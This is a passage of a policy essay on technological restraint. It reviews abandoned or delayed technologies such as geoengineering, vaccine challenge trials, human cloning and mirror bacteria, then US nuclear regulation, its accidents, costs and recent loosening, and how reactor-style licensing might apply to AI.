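Maas has tried to collect the cases that lists of inventions leave out. In an online comment, he says he has about 160 candidates for technological delay, restraint or abandonment, many of which need much more analysis. The Verfassungsblog essay describes some of the most striking. The physicist Edward Teller proposed a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima, but nobody built it. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up on radiological weapons that would have spread "death dust". Governments began or considered 31 to 38 nuclear weapons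 programmes and abandoned most of them. A Soviet committee rejected a national computer network that might have become an early internet.

The reasons vary. Sometimes nobody had the idea. People had been weaving for about five thousand years before somebody introduced the flying shuttle in 1733, though it is a simple device that speeds up a loom. English investors avoided mechanical sawmills for centuries, partly because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. In other cases officials fought over budgets, or worried about treaties and public opinion. Only some of these cases are restraint, meaning a decision to delay, limit or forgo a technology that someone has reason to want. The late arrival of the flying shuttle is not, because nobody had thought of the device and decided against it.

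Several other cases are doubtful too. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars to a view that petrol cars were more masculine, but petrol cars could also travel much further and refuel in minutes. He also lists Project West Ford, an American plan to put half a billion copper needles in orbit to reflect radio signals. The United States carried out the plan in 1963, then lost interest because communications satellites worked better. Another of his examples is the nuclear-powered cruise missile. The United States stopped developing these in 1964, but that did not stop Russia from building one, which it announced in 2018 and said in 2025 had flown thousands of kilometres.

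Maas thinks that such lists are more likely to miss cases of restraint than to exaggerate them. People remember dangerous weapons and failed treaties, while proposals that nobody carried out get little attention. When a state gives up a promising technology, later observers tend to assume that it would never have worked. This is a fair point, but there is also an opposite bias. Most projects fail for ordinary reasons such as cost, and someone looking for restraint will sometimes mistake such a failure for a wise decision.

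He concludes that countries have held back more often than their interests would suggest, and more often than people at the time expected, so nobody should dismiss restraint as impossible. But he thinks AI lacks several things that made restraint easier in the past. Some of the abandoned technologies would have taken many years to build, with an uncertain reward and nothing useful to sell along the way. Often a single institution controlled the work and could end it, or the public disliked the idea. AI developers make money at every stage, and several of them compete. AI may no longer lack public opposition, which has grown since he wrote in 2022.

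### Cheap benefits that nobody took

The research group AI Impacts has studied a few "technological temptations" in more depth. These are cases in which somebody could have gained a great deal from a technology but held back because it would have harmed others. Its most dramatic example is stratospheric aerosol injection, in which aircraft would spread reflective particles high in the atmosphere to cool the planet. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) estimates that this would have direct costs of $1 billion to $10 billion a year, and that the benefits to the world could reach $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century.

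Nobody has done geoengineering on any serious scale. Until 2006 the subject was nearly taboo among climate scientists, who published one or two papers on it a year. Then Paul Crutzen, a Nobel-winning atmospheric chemist, wrote in favour of research, and by 2009 the number had risen to more than 50 a year. Most climate scientists still opposed geoengineering, so public funders rarely paid for research on it, and environmental groups campaigned against individual outdoor tests. Researchers tried twice after 2010 to run outdoor experiments with these particles, and by March 2023 neither had gone ahead. Governments then cited the lack of research as a reason not to use the technique, so opponents had in effect blocked it by preventing research that might have shown it was safe.

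That restraint is impressive, but the temptation was smaller than the headline numbers suggest, because no country would receive the whole benefit. AI Impacts puts the net gain to a large country at around $10 billion a year, perhaps a hundredth or a thousandth of the gain to the world. A government would have to weigh that gain against unknown side effects and the anger of its neighbours, who might blame it for droughts. The restraint may also be weakening. In 2025 a British government agency began funding a programme that includes small outdoor experiments, and Stardust, a start-up that hopes to sell the technology to governments, raised $60 million.

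AI Impacts has also studied vaccine challenge trials, in which researchers vaccinate volunteers and then deliberately infect them. In an ordinary trial, researchers have to wait until enough people catch the disease by chance. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* estimates that challenge trials could have brought Covid vaccines forward by more than a month, and its *Incentivized technologies not pursued* puts the value at stake at between 100,000 and a million lives and at least $1 trillion. These figures are very rough, and the organisation's own summary gives a more cautious "many thousands of lives". Researchers did not infect anyone in a Covid challenge trial until several vaccines had been approved.

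The restraint here came mainly from medical ethics committees, which have the same reason as nuclear regulators to be too cautious. A company that ignored them would have lost its standing with doctors and perhaps its business. Researchers already knew how to run challenge trials, having run at least 60 for other diseases between 1970 and 2018. This is one of the clearest cases of restraint because a rule stopped something that was technically feasible and would have greatly benefited the public.

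But the rule only delayed vaccines by a month or two. The companies also had little to gain from breaking it, because governments wanted every dose that Pfizer and Moderna could make and would have wanted those doses just as much a month later. AI Impacts admits that this is the biggest reason to doubt that its cases show strong resistance to temptation. Society lost a lot by waiting, but it isn't clear that anyone who could have gone ahead lost much.

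### Human cloning and mirror bacteria

Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, was born in 1996. Many people expected human clones within a few years, but as far as anyone knows, nobody has cloned a person. In 2002 a company with links to a religious sect announced that it had produced a cloned baby, but it never offered any proof. Dozens of countries passed laws against human cloning, and in 2005 the United Nations adopted a non-binding declaration against it. The United States still has no federal law that specifically forbids it.

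Laws and public disgust have probably helped prevent human cloning, but so has its difficulty. The researchers who made Dolly began with 277 reconstructed eggs and got one lamb. In 2018 a Chinese team announced the first monkeys cloned by the same basic method, having placed 79 embryos in 21 surrogate mothers to get two healthy infants. Anyone who tried this with people would have to accept many failed pregnancies and perhaps badly ill children. There is also little to gain, since most people who want a child have better options and no country would become richer or stronger by having clones.

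Gene editing shows how much the strength of a taboo can depend on one person. Most scientists agreed that nobody should yet use it to make babies. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had done so, apparently hoping to become famous. A Chinese court sent him to prison for three years. His technique was much cheaper and more reliable than cloning, and needed only a small team. Widespread disapproval had delayed the first gene-edited babies by a few years at most.

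Scientists have tried to act earlier with mirror bacteria. Many of the molecules of life can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but living things use only one form of each. Proteins, for example, are made of left-handed amino acids. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that such an organism might escape human and animal immune systems, as well as the viruses and other predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check. If it could feed itself in the wild, it might spread without limit.

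The scientists recommended that nobody try to create a mirror bacterium and that funders refuse to pay for the attempt. Some of them had been working towards one, including Kate Adamala, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, who gave up her research on mirror cells. This is real restraint, because people with the skills and curiosity to do the work decided against it. It has also required little sacrifice so far. The scientists thought that a mirror bacterium was at least ten years away, so no laboratory had to destroy a finished product or disappoint customers. Their proposal also leaves chemists free to make individual mirror molecules, which may be useful as medicines and can't reproduce. Restraint will be harder if other advances make mirror bacteria easy enough for a small team to create.

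### How close these cases come to AI

The table groups the main examples by what held people back and how much they could have gained by going ahead. It counts only gains to those who could have used the technology, since benefits to everyone else tempt them much less.

| Technology | What held people back | Gain to those who could have gone ahead | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covid vaccine challenge trials | Ethics committees and professional norms | Small for the companies | A delay of a month or more |
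| Geoengineering | Scientists' opposition and campaigns against experiments | Around $10 billion a year for a large country | No large-scale use, but research is growing |
| Human cloning | Laws, disgust and medical risk | Small | No confirmed case |
| Mirror bacteria | A warning from scientists in the field | Small for now | Too early to judge |
| Nuclear-powered aircraft | Cost, danger and better alternatives | Some military value, until missiles did the job | The United States cancelled its project in 1961 |
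| Nuclear weapons, in most countries that considered them | Cost, politics, treaties and protection by allies | Large military value, little commercial value | Most programmes ended, but nine states have weapons |

None of these cases matches AI. A company that leads in AI could make enormous profits, and a country that leads could also gain a military advantage. AI Impacts expected AI developers to capture more of the value they create than nuclear power companies or geoengineers could, citing Microsoft's then-recent $10 billion investment in OpenAI. Nuclear weapons are the closest military comparison. Many countries chose not to build them, but often because a nuclear-armed ally had promised to defend them. The most powerful states did build them, and those are the states that would have to refrain from building advanced AI.

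Restraint on AI would also come at a later stage. The taboo on geoengineering worked because it kept a small field from growing, and the warning about mirror bacteria reached a handful of laboratories. AI already has a huge body of research and a large workforce whose careers depend on it. AI Impacts adds that slowing the use of a technology often slows its development, because engineers learn by building more of it. Countries that stopped building nuclear plants, for instance, also stopped learning how to build them cheaply. This effect may be weaker for AI, since a company can learn a great deal from a model it uses only internally.

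Restraint may also have to be more reliable for AI than for most other technologies in the table. If somebody breaks the rules on vaccine trials, a few volunteers may suffer. If a second country builds badly designed reactors, the danger roughly doubles. But a single sufficiently powerful AI system might endanger everyone, in which case restraint that works nine times out of ten isn't good enough. Among the other entries in the table, only mirror bacteria, and perhaps nuclear weapons, share this feature.

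The comparison with mirror bacteria also offers some hope. Scientists gave up that research partly because the organism would threaten its creators along with everyone else. Leaders who saw superintelligence the same way would have less reason to race, as in the version of the game where racing alone is worth little. Restraint on AI could also be useful even if it didn't last as long as the restraint on human cloning. The table includes delays of several years for technologies that were cheaper to build and needed less equipment than frontier AI.

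The kind of restraint matters as much as how often restraint has succeeded. Ethics committees and research funders can restrain researchers, who can't easily work without their approval or money. Disgust and professional norms are less reliable, as He Jiankui showed. Frontier AI developers have plenty of private money and don't need a committee's permission, so a limit on AI would probably have to rely on controlling their supply of chips. Norms could supplement that control, but they are unlikely on their own to hold back companies that expect to make a fortune.

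### "Not yet" and "not built"

No observation could disprove the claim that people will build whatever they can, because its defenders can always say that an unbuilt technology will come later. The same is true of Bostrom's completion conjecture, since it is about the long run. The claim may still be true, but it is nearly useless for deciding what to do about AI in the next ten years.

People who believe in restraint can make the opposite mistake of treating the absence of a technology as proof that someone held back. The technology may be impossible or too expensive, or something else may do the job better, as missiles did for nuclear-powered aircraft. Establishing that restraint occurred requires evidence that the technology was feasible, that a person or state with the means had reason to want it, and that they would have gone ahead without the rule, norm or fear that supposedly stopped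 them. Challenge trials meet these conditions fairly well. Mirror bacteria are not yet feasible, so we can say only that some scientists have stopped trying to make them.

Whether the lack of human clones needs explaining depends on how long human cloning has been possible. Suppose it has been feasible since scientists announced Dolly the sheep in 1997, and that somebody had a 10 per cent chance each year of producing a cloned child. The chance of no clones in the 29 years since then would be about 5 per cent (0.9^29), so something has probably kept the annual chance below 10 per cent. But if human cloning became practical only when scientists announced cloned monkeys in 2018, the chance of no clones so far would be about 40 per cent, and their absence would need little explanation. It is also possible that someone has cloned a child secretly, because a cloned child would look like any other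 child.

A testable claim about AI needs a date and a condition. One example is that somebody will build superintelligence by 2036 even if the United States and China agree to prevent it and control the supply of chips. Another is that such an agreement would delay superintelligence by at least five years. The historical cases can't show which claim is right, because none involved such an agreement about a technology that offered so much money and power.

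## What regulation did for nuclear power, and what it cost

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened the nuclear business to American companies and gave the Atomic Energy Commission the job of both encouraging nuclear power and keeping it safe. According to *Our History*, an account by the Commission's successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the agency tried to protect the public without imposing rules so heavy that they would stop the industry from growing. During the 1960s, a growing number of critics complained that its standards for radiation, reactor safety and plant siting were too weak.

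By 1974 even supporters of nuclear power wanted separate agencies to promote it and regulate its safety. President Ford signed the law that split the Atomic Energy Commission in October (Wellock and Boyle, 2025), and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission opened the following January, responsible only for safety. Research and promotion went to an agency that later became part of the Department of Energy.

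The NRC faced a serious accident within its first ten weeks. At Browns Ferry, a plant in Alabama, a worker was checking for air leaks with a lit candle, according to the NRC's history of its first fifty years. The flame ignited foam around electrical cables. The fire destroyed about 1,600 cables and disabled most of one reactor's emergency cooling. The plant had spare cooling systems, but many of their cables ran through the same space. The operators prevented core damage by using a pump not intended for emergencies.

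### Licences, layers and insurance

For decades an American company needed one licence to build a reactor and another to run it. To get them, it had to show the NRC's engineers how the plant would survive a list of possible accidents, such as a broken cooling pipe. A company could pay for a whole plant and then be unable to open it. The Shoreham plant on Long Island was ready by the mid-1980s, but by then the NRC required an evacuation plan, and the county insisted that no workable plan existed. Shoreham cost about $6 billion and never went into commercial service. Since 1989 companies have been able to apply for a single licence that covers both construction and operation.

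The main principle of reactor design is defence in depth. Engineers work out how a crisis could happen and then add several levels of protection against it, as E&E News' *NRC historian details ‘safe enough’ reactor debate* explains. Solid fuel pellets trap most of the radioactive material, and sealed metal tubes surround the pellets. The tubes sit in a thick steel vessel inside a containment building of steel and reinforced concrete. If all of these fail, the authorities evacuate people living nearby. The layers multiply each other's protection only if no single event can make several fail at once, which is why the fire started by a candle at Browns Ferry was so alarming.

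The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 determines who pays after a nuclear accident. Insurers had refused to cover the full cost of a disaster, and companies would not build reactors without insurance. Today, each site carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of every large American reactor must contribute up to about $160 million per reactor, for a total of around $16 billion. If that is not enough, Congress decides what to do. The Fukushima accident has cost Japan well over $100 billion, so the public would bear most of the cost of an accident on that scale. Critics reasonably call this a subsidy, but it also gives each company a financial reason to worry about how its competitors run their plants.

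### Three accidents and the rules they changed

On 28 March 1979 a valve at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators believed from misleading instrument readings that the system held too much water, so they cut back the emergency pumps. About half of the core melted, but the containment building held and little radiation escaped.

Regulators had concentrated on large, sudden failures such as a burst pipe, but this accident began with a small fault and a misunderstanding. The NRC then put much more emphasis on operators' training, emergency planning and the way small equipment failures can grow. It also paid closer attention to each plant's history. Eighteen months before the accident, the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators there had also cut back the pumps before they realised what was wrong. An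 engineer at the company that designed both reactors wrote a memo urging clearer instructions, but the warning never reached the operators at Three Mile Island. Today operators must tell the NRC about the most serious events within an hour and send a written report within 60 days, so that other plants can learn from it.

The companies also started to inspect one another. In December 1979 they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends teams that include staff from other plants to observe and grade each plant. INPO keeps its reports confidential so that operators can be frank. Chief executives learn each other's grades, and a poor grade can raise a plant's insurance premium. But peer pressure was not always enough. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect, and in 1987 the NRC shut the plant down because operators had been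 sleeping on duty.

Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, was a far worse accident. On 26 April 1986, its operators ran a test with several safety systems switched off. In this type of reactor, power could rise as the cooling water boiled, and inserting the control rods briefly raised it further. The reactor exploded, and it had no full containment building to hold in the radioactive material. Soviet engineers modified the remaining reactors of this type. Western regulators changed few of their design rules because Western reactors did not have the same faults.

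The larger changes were international. Governments agreed within months to warn each other promptly of accidents, and in 1989 operators founded a worldwide association to do what INPO did in the United States. Countries also review each other's safety reports under a 1994 treaty. The NRC prepared the latest American report, *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026), with INPO.

On 11 March 2011, an earthquake cut the outside power supply to the Fukushima plant in Japan, and a tsunami then flooded most of its backup generators. Three reactor cores melted. The plant's owner had calculated in 2008 that a wave of more than 15 metres was possible, but had not built defences against one. Japan's nuclear regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, an arrangement much like the one Congress had ended in 1974. Japan replaced the regulator with an independent body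 in 2012. The NRC ordered American plants to keep portable pumps and generators where a flood or earthquake would not destroy them, and to recheck which natural disasters the plants could survive.

### Calculating the risk of a meltdown

Regulators can't wait for enough meltdowns to learn how often they happen, so they use probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates this from the failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts that fail often enough to count. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016) describes the method as answering three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be.

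Suppose a reactor loses outside power once every 20 years. It has two backup generators, and each fails to start one time in 50. If both fail, batteries keep the cooling going for a few hours, and the crew fails to restore power in time in one case out of five. The frequency of core damage from this sequence of failures is

0.05 × 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.2 = 0.000004 per year,

or once in 250,000 years. These numbers are invented, but the method is the real one.

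Now suppose that a flood large enough to cut the outside power and drown both generators happens once in 2,000 years, and that the crew then fails to restore power in time half the time. Core damage from this sequence occurs once in 4,000 years (0.0005 × 0.5 = 0.00025). The sequence accounts for over 98 per cent of the total, and a second generator does nothing to prevent it. If the owner moves one generator uphill, core damage from the flood also requires that generator to fail, so the frequency falls to once in 200,000 years. Through this analysis, the owner has found a cheap improvement that matters more than several expensive ones. Regulators can also use such analysis to identify rules that achieve little. Siu and colleagues note that the NRC relaxed some requirements for controlling explosive gas after risk assessments showed that those requirements would not help in the accidents that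 mattered most.

To get the total risk, analysts multiply the frequency of each sequence by its consequences and add the results. The table shows this calculation for a reactor with a core-damage frequency of 1 in 10,000 per year, whose containment holds nine times out of ten. The death tolls are also invented.

| Outcome | Frequency per year | Deaths if it happens | Average deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
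| Core damage, containment holds | 0.00009 | 10 | 0.0009 |
| Core damage, containment fails | 0.00001 | 2,000 | 0.02 |
| Total | 0.0001 | | about 0.021 |

Nearly all the risk comes from the rarer outcome, so a stronger containment building could help more than another pump. One death every 48 years and 2,000 deaths every 96,000 years average out to the same number of deaths per year, but the public and insurers treat them differently. Siu and colleagues therefore prefer to keep the three answers separate.

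The NRC has used a core-damage frequency of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year as a subsidiary goal, where a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year. At that rate, the world's 400 reactors would have one core-damage accident every 25 years on average.

The world's power reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years. At the goal of one major accident per 10,000 reactor-years, two would be expected, and there were three, counting Fukushima as one. Chance alone would produce three or more about a third of the time, so this record does not show that the true rate is higher than the goal. The record looks worse if each of the three Fukushima reactors counts separately, or if smaller accidents are included. Siu and colleagues list estimates from worldwide accident statistics ranging from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 500 per reactor-year. Risk assessments of individual American plants give much lower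 figures, from about 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 250,000.

Critics saw this gap as proof that the calculations were too optimistic. Siu and colleagues reply that worldwide averages treat every reactor as identical and ignore improvements since the accidents. They have a point, since Chernobyl is weak evidence of the risk at a plant in Ohio. But a risk assessment covers only the accidents that analysts think of, and if they underestimate the largest possible wave, every number that follows can be wrong. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a longtime critic of the NRC, also complained that the studies considered only damage to the core and left out the pools where plants store used fuel.

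The method has nevertheless given useful warnings. A 1975 study for the NRC, the first full-scale assessment of this kind, found that small leaks and human error contributed more to the risk than the large pipe breaks that worried regulators. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its support for the study's summary, after reviewers objected that it understated the uncertainty. Two months later, a small leak and human error melted half the core at Three Mile Island.

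### Deaths per unit of electricity

Our World in Data's *What are the safest and cleanest sources of energy?* compares energy sources by deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity, roughly what 150,000 people in the European Union use in a year. Coal causes about 25 deaths, gas about 3 and nuclear power 0.03, including deaths from accidents and air pollution. The site last revised these rates in 2022.

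The nuclear figure includes 433 deaths from Chernobyl and 2,314 from Fukushima. Most of the Fukushima deaths came from the evacuation, which was especially hard on old and sick people, and Japan has attributed only one death to radiation. The Chernobyl figure is lower than many others because it leaves out most of the cancers that small doses might cause across Europe. One well-known estimate is that these cancers will cause about 16,000 deaths by 2065. Using that number would raise the nuclear rate to about 0.2, still a small fraction of the rate for gas. The coal and gas figures are probably too low as well. They come from a 2007 study of European plants with good pollution controls, and Our World in Data thinks the true global rates could be four to nine times higher.

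Most of nuclear power's safety advantage over coal comes from the fact that reactors do not burn anything, rather than from regulation, so even a badly regulated nuclear industry could be much safer than a well-regulated coal industry. The world's reactors generate about 2,700 terawatt-hours a year, and coal plants would kill about 67,000 people to produce the same amount. Even on the estimate that Chernobyl caused 16,000 deaths, nuclear power would need about four such accidents a year to be as deadly.

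Regulated reactors seem, on the whole, to be safer than less regulated ones. American rules required a containment building at Three Mile Island, while Soviet rules did not require a full one at Chernobyl. Automatic emergency shutdowns at American plants fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one by the late 1990s. No American power reactor has suffered core damage since 1979, in roughly 4,600 reactor-years. The chance of such a record would be 1 per cent if the risk were 1 in 1,000 per reactor-year, and 63 per cent if it were 1 in 10,000. So the risk is very probably well below 1 in 1,000, though the record can't show whether plants have met the NRC's goal or beaten it by a wide margin.

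These improvements mainly burdened companies that wanted to build new plants, and did not ruin those that already owned reactors. American plants ran at less than 60 per cent of capacity in 1980 and have run at about 90 per cent since the early 2000s, partly because well-maintained equipment breaks down less.

### Why reactors became so expensive

American reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s, and cost 9 times as much, according to AI Impacts. The group mainly blames the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which kept tightening its rules, and thinks changes during construction did the most damage. A builder who has poured the concrete may have to break it up to move a pipe. Delay also adds interest costs. A company that borrows at 10 per cent and spends its money evenly over 12 years instead of five will pay about 50 per cent more for the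 same plant.

AI Impacts also estimates what Americans lost. If better rules had made nuclear electricity $20 per megawatt-hour cheaper than coal, and a fifth of the country's electricity had switched from coal to nuclear, consumers would save $16 billion a year. Cleaner air would prevent about 20,000 deaths a year, or 2,000 if the new reactors replaced gas instead. The 20,000 figure fits the past better than the present, since coal supplied about half of American electricity in 1990 and supplies less than a fifth now. But even a small fraction of that number would far exceed the total deaths from nuclear accidents in the United States.

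It is much less certain how much of the ninefold rise came from regulation. Electricity demand grew more slowly after the 1973 oil crisis, so some companies delayed plants they no longer needed. Interest rates also rose steeply. Many companies ordered customised designs and began building before the engineers had finished drawing them, so they would have had to redo some of the work under any rules. A 2020 study of American construction costs by Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues found that most of the rise between 1976 and 1987 came from indirect costs such as engineering and supervision. Either regulation or poor planning could explain that finding, because new safety rules and badly planned work both take up supervisors' time.

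Reactor costs rose in most other countries after 1970, though usually by less than in the United States, which suggests that American rules were not the only problem. South Korea is the main exception. It builds reactors for about a quarter of the American cost, using designs that descend partly from American ones. Its experienced crews build the same design repeatedly, an approach that lets a country meet demanding safety standards without paying American prices. But South Korea also had a scandal over counterfeit parts in 2013, so some of its savings may have reduced safety.

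The two newest American reactors, which opened at the Vogtle plant in Georgia in 2023 and 2024, follow the same pattern. They cost about $35 billion, more than twice the original estimate, and finished seven years late. Before the NRC approved them in 2012, a rule about aircraft crashes had forced the designers to change the outer building, but most of the later trouble came from an unfinished design, faulty components and inexperienced workers. The main contractor went bankrupt in 2017. Companies had built hardly any reactors in the United States for 30 years, and earlier regulation may be part of the reason they had lost the skills to do it.

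Regulation probably caused a large part of the rise but not all of it, and changes to the rules probably did more harm than their strictness. A containment building is expensive, but a company can plan for it. A requirement added when the building is half finished can cost far more and add less safety. Yet the NRC could hardly have ignored what it learned from Browns Ferry and Three Mile Island. Regulators who learn from accidents have to change their rules, and a plant that takes ten years to build will probably be under construction when they do.

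Protesters also played a part. AI Impacts suspects, but is not sure, that some activists deliberately used safety rules to make plants unaffordable. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* describes opponents of plants such as Diablo Canyon in California more favorably, as people who became experts at finding real faults and started American safety culture. The same activists could have found real faults and also used safety rules to raise costs.

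### Looser rules since 2025

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to rewrite nearly all its regulations within 18 months. His order, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025), states that between 1954 and 1978 the United States authorised 133 reactors that companies went on to complete, but that only two of those authorised since have entered commercial operation. Trump blames the NRC for guarding against remote risks while ignoring dangers, such as air pollution, from other energy sources.

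His complaint about pollution is fair, but the numbers are not evidence that the NRC was the main obstacle. Between 2012 and 2018 it licensed 14 large reactors, and companies finished only the two at Vogtle. Most of the others were stopped by cheap natural gas and high building costs, and past regulation may deserve some of the blame for those costs.

Under the order, the NRC must decide on a new reactor within 18 months and cut its staff, although teams that license new reactors may grow. It must also count "facilitating nuclear power" as part of its mission. Congress had already told it in 2024 not to limit nuclear energy unnecessarily. The NRC still does not develop or sell reactors, but it is closer to the double role that discredited its predecessor than it has been for 50 years.

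By October 2026 the NRC had finalised its first major change to reactor rules under the order (Newsroom America, *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing*, 2026). Companies can now use test results from reactors that the energy or defence department has already authorised. They must still meet the NRC's requirements and explain how their reactor differs from the one tested, so this looks like a sensible way to avoid repeating work. In November the agency limited its independent committee of safety experts mainly to new designs and serious safety questions (Newsroom America, *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing*, 2026). A much larger proposal from July runs to 553 pages (Patel, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, 2026).

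The most disputed change concerns radiation. For 50 years American plants have had to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable", even when they are already below the legal limit. *As Trump boosts nuclear power* (McDermott, 2026) reports that the NRC wants to drop this principle and keep the limits. Supporters of the change say the principle gave companies a target that kept changing. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists answers that the principle already allows trade-offs against cost, and that the NRC should improve it instead. A good argument for flexibility is that full protective gear slows workers down and can cause heat stress, which could do more harm than the radiation the gear keeps out.

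The NRC also wants to raise its standard for radioactive emissions from 10 to 25 millirem a year, which it calculates for an imaginary person living at the plant's boundary. A chest X-ray gives about 10 millirem. On the usual assumption that cancer risk rises in proportion to dose, each year at 25 millirem would add about a 1 in 80,000 chance of dying of cancer. Trump's order rejects that assumption, and scientists can't easily test it because any effect of such low doses is too small to detect. Real neighbours would receive much less, so the direct danger from this change is slight. The danger to workers could be greater, because their legal limit is 5,000 millirem a year, well above the average of 2,000 that an international expert body recommends. Most workers now receive far less than either, partly because of the principle that the NRC wants to abandon.

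Demand from AI companies is one reason for the hurry. McDermott links Trump's plan to quadruple nuclear capacity with data centres' need for electricity, and the order lists AI among the industries that reactors could power. Commonweal reports that Microsoft arranged to buy power from a revived Three Mile Island, and that Google and Amazon made deals with companies developing small reactors. Microsoft's power would come from the plant's undamaged reactor, which ran until 2019 and closed because it was losing money.

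Investors doubt that reactors will earn back their cost. Wealthy customers who will sign long contracts could solve that problem, but no regulator can. Politicians had been attacking the NRC for decades, so AI did not create the campaign to loosen the rules. Reaching Trump's target would take about a dozen large new reactors every year until 2050. Even quick approvals won't provide much electricity for the data centres that companies are building now, though restarting closed reactors may help sooner.

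The last period of pressure on the NRC ended with a bad scare. In the 1990s members of Congress threatened its budget, and it became more accommodating. In late 2001 it let the Davis-Besse plant put off an inspection by several weeks. Workers then found that acid had eaten a football-sized hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the cooling water. The NRC's inspector general later concluded that concern for the owner's finances had influenced the delay. Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, in *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation*, find that the present reforms have made the NRC more efficient, but they warn that badly targeted changes could undermine public confidence, which an accident would undermine much faster.

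### France, Germany and Italy

France, Germany and Italy are rich neighbours with capable engineers, and all three ran nuclear plants in the 1970s, but they then made very different choices.

France had little oil, and after the price shock of 1973 its prime minister, Pierre Messmer, announced a huge programme of reactors without a debate in parliament. The state-owned electricity company built more than 50 in about 20 years, mostly to a few standard designs. Protesters had little success against a determined central government, and nuclear power still supplies around 70 per cent of French electricity.

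Standard designs kept costs down, but reactors built to the same design could share a fault. In 2022, during Europe's worst energy crisis for decades, the company shut down several reactors to check their pipes for cracks. France has also lost some of its skill at building reactors. Its newest, at Flamanville, joined the grid in December 2024, 12 years late and at about four times the original estimate. President Macron has still planned at least six more.

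In Germany, local opposition to a plant at Wyhl in the 1970s grew into a national movement that helped create the Green Party. No company began a new reactor after 1982. A government that included the Greens later decided to phase out nuclear power. Angela Merkel's government postponed the closures in 2010, but reversed that decision within days of the Fukushima accident. The last three reactors closed in April 2023.

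The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated the effects of the first closures by modelling how German power stations would have run if the reactors had stayed open. According to AI Impacts, shutting about half of the reactors caused 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution, because coal plants replaced much of the lost electricity. It also added $1.6 billion a year in operating costs and $1.8 billion in climate damage, while avoiding nuclear waste and accidents was worth only $0.2 billion a year.

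The death estimate is plausible. At 25 deaths per terawatt-hour, 1,100 deaths would come from about 44 terawatt-hours of coal power, and the eight reactors that Germany closed in 2011 could have produced around 60. But the study covers the years up to 2017, and Germany now burns much less coal, so the same closures would probably cause fewer deaths today. Chancellor Friedrich Merz called the phase-out a serious strategic mistake in January 2026. Reversing it would be hard because demolition is well under way, and engineers blew up the cooling towers of the Gundremmingen plant in October 2025.

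Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, the year after Chernobyl, and by 1990 the country had closed all four of its plants. A later government called this a terrible mistake that had cost more than €50 billion, and planned new reactors. In 2011, three months after Fukushima, 94 per cent of voters rejected the plan. In 2025 the cabinet approved a bill to allow nuclear power again, but Italy still had no working reactor in 2026. It imports a lot of electricity, including some from French reactors.

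Austria had finished building a nuclear reactor at Zwentendorf when voters rejected it in a 1978 referendum, by 50.5 per cent to 49.5. The plant has never produced nuclear electricity.

These decisions are hard to reconcile with strong technological determinism. All three countries had the same science and similar reasons to want cheap electricity. Votes, protests and ministers' decisions led France to rely on reactors, Germany to close working ones, and Austria to abandon one that it had already paid for. This evidence supports Commonweal's criticism of companies and politicians for describing a nuclear future as inevitable, although its case against nuclear power overlooks how many people die from burning coal.

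The evidence is weaker against other versions of the inevitability claim. Nobody prevented the invention of the reactor, and more than 400 now operate worldwide. Countries that gave up nuclear power had other ways to get electricity, as Barnett and colleagues pointed out, and they did not fear that France would use its cheap power to conquer them. These national choices show that governments can refuse a useful technology for decades, even when refusing costs billions of dollars and leads to many deaths, but not that every government would refuse one at the same time. Refusing can also be a poor choice. Germany's government acted decisively after the Fukushima accident in Japan, and the coal smoke that followed probably killed more Germans than the country's reactors ever had.

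## Whether reactor safety rules can be applied to AI

Even if regulation has made reactors safer, it may be a poor precedent for AI if its tools work only on machines like reactors. Researchers have proposed AI versions of nearly all of those tools. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The works on safety rules within a single country are fairly new, and Hatz finds them quite optimistic. Many also draw on aviation, medicines and finance. Their optimism is easier to justify for the institutions of reactor safety than for its calculations.

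The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the US House of Representatives, would create several of these institutions. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, announced it in July 2026 with Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and four other members. Its details are still changing. Trahan released an updated summary in November, before the full text was ready, according to Targeted News Service.

### Permission to operate

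A licensing rule would bar companies from releasing an AI model, or perhaps from training it, without a regulator's approval. No American or European law requires such approval. China has reviewed public chatbots since 2023, but mainly to control their output.

The FRONTIER Act would not require a licence either. It would apply to models whose training takes more than 10^26 operations. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office, developers would have to publish a report on such a model's abilities and risks by the time they deployed it. The government could restrict a model for catastrophic risk only if it found the danger imminent. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless officials made a fresh finding. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that senators were discussing a broader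 power in September, which would let the government block the release of models it considers unsafe. Companies could challenge a decision in federal court.

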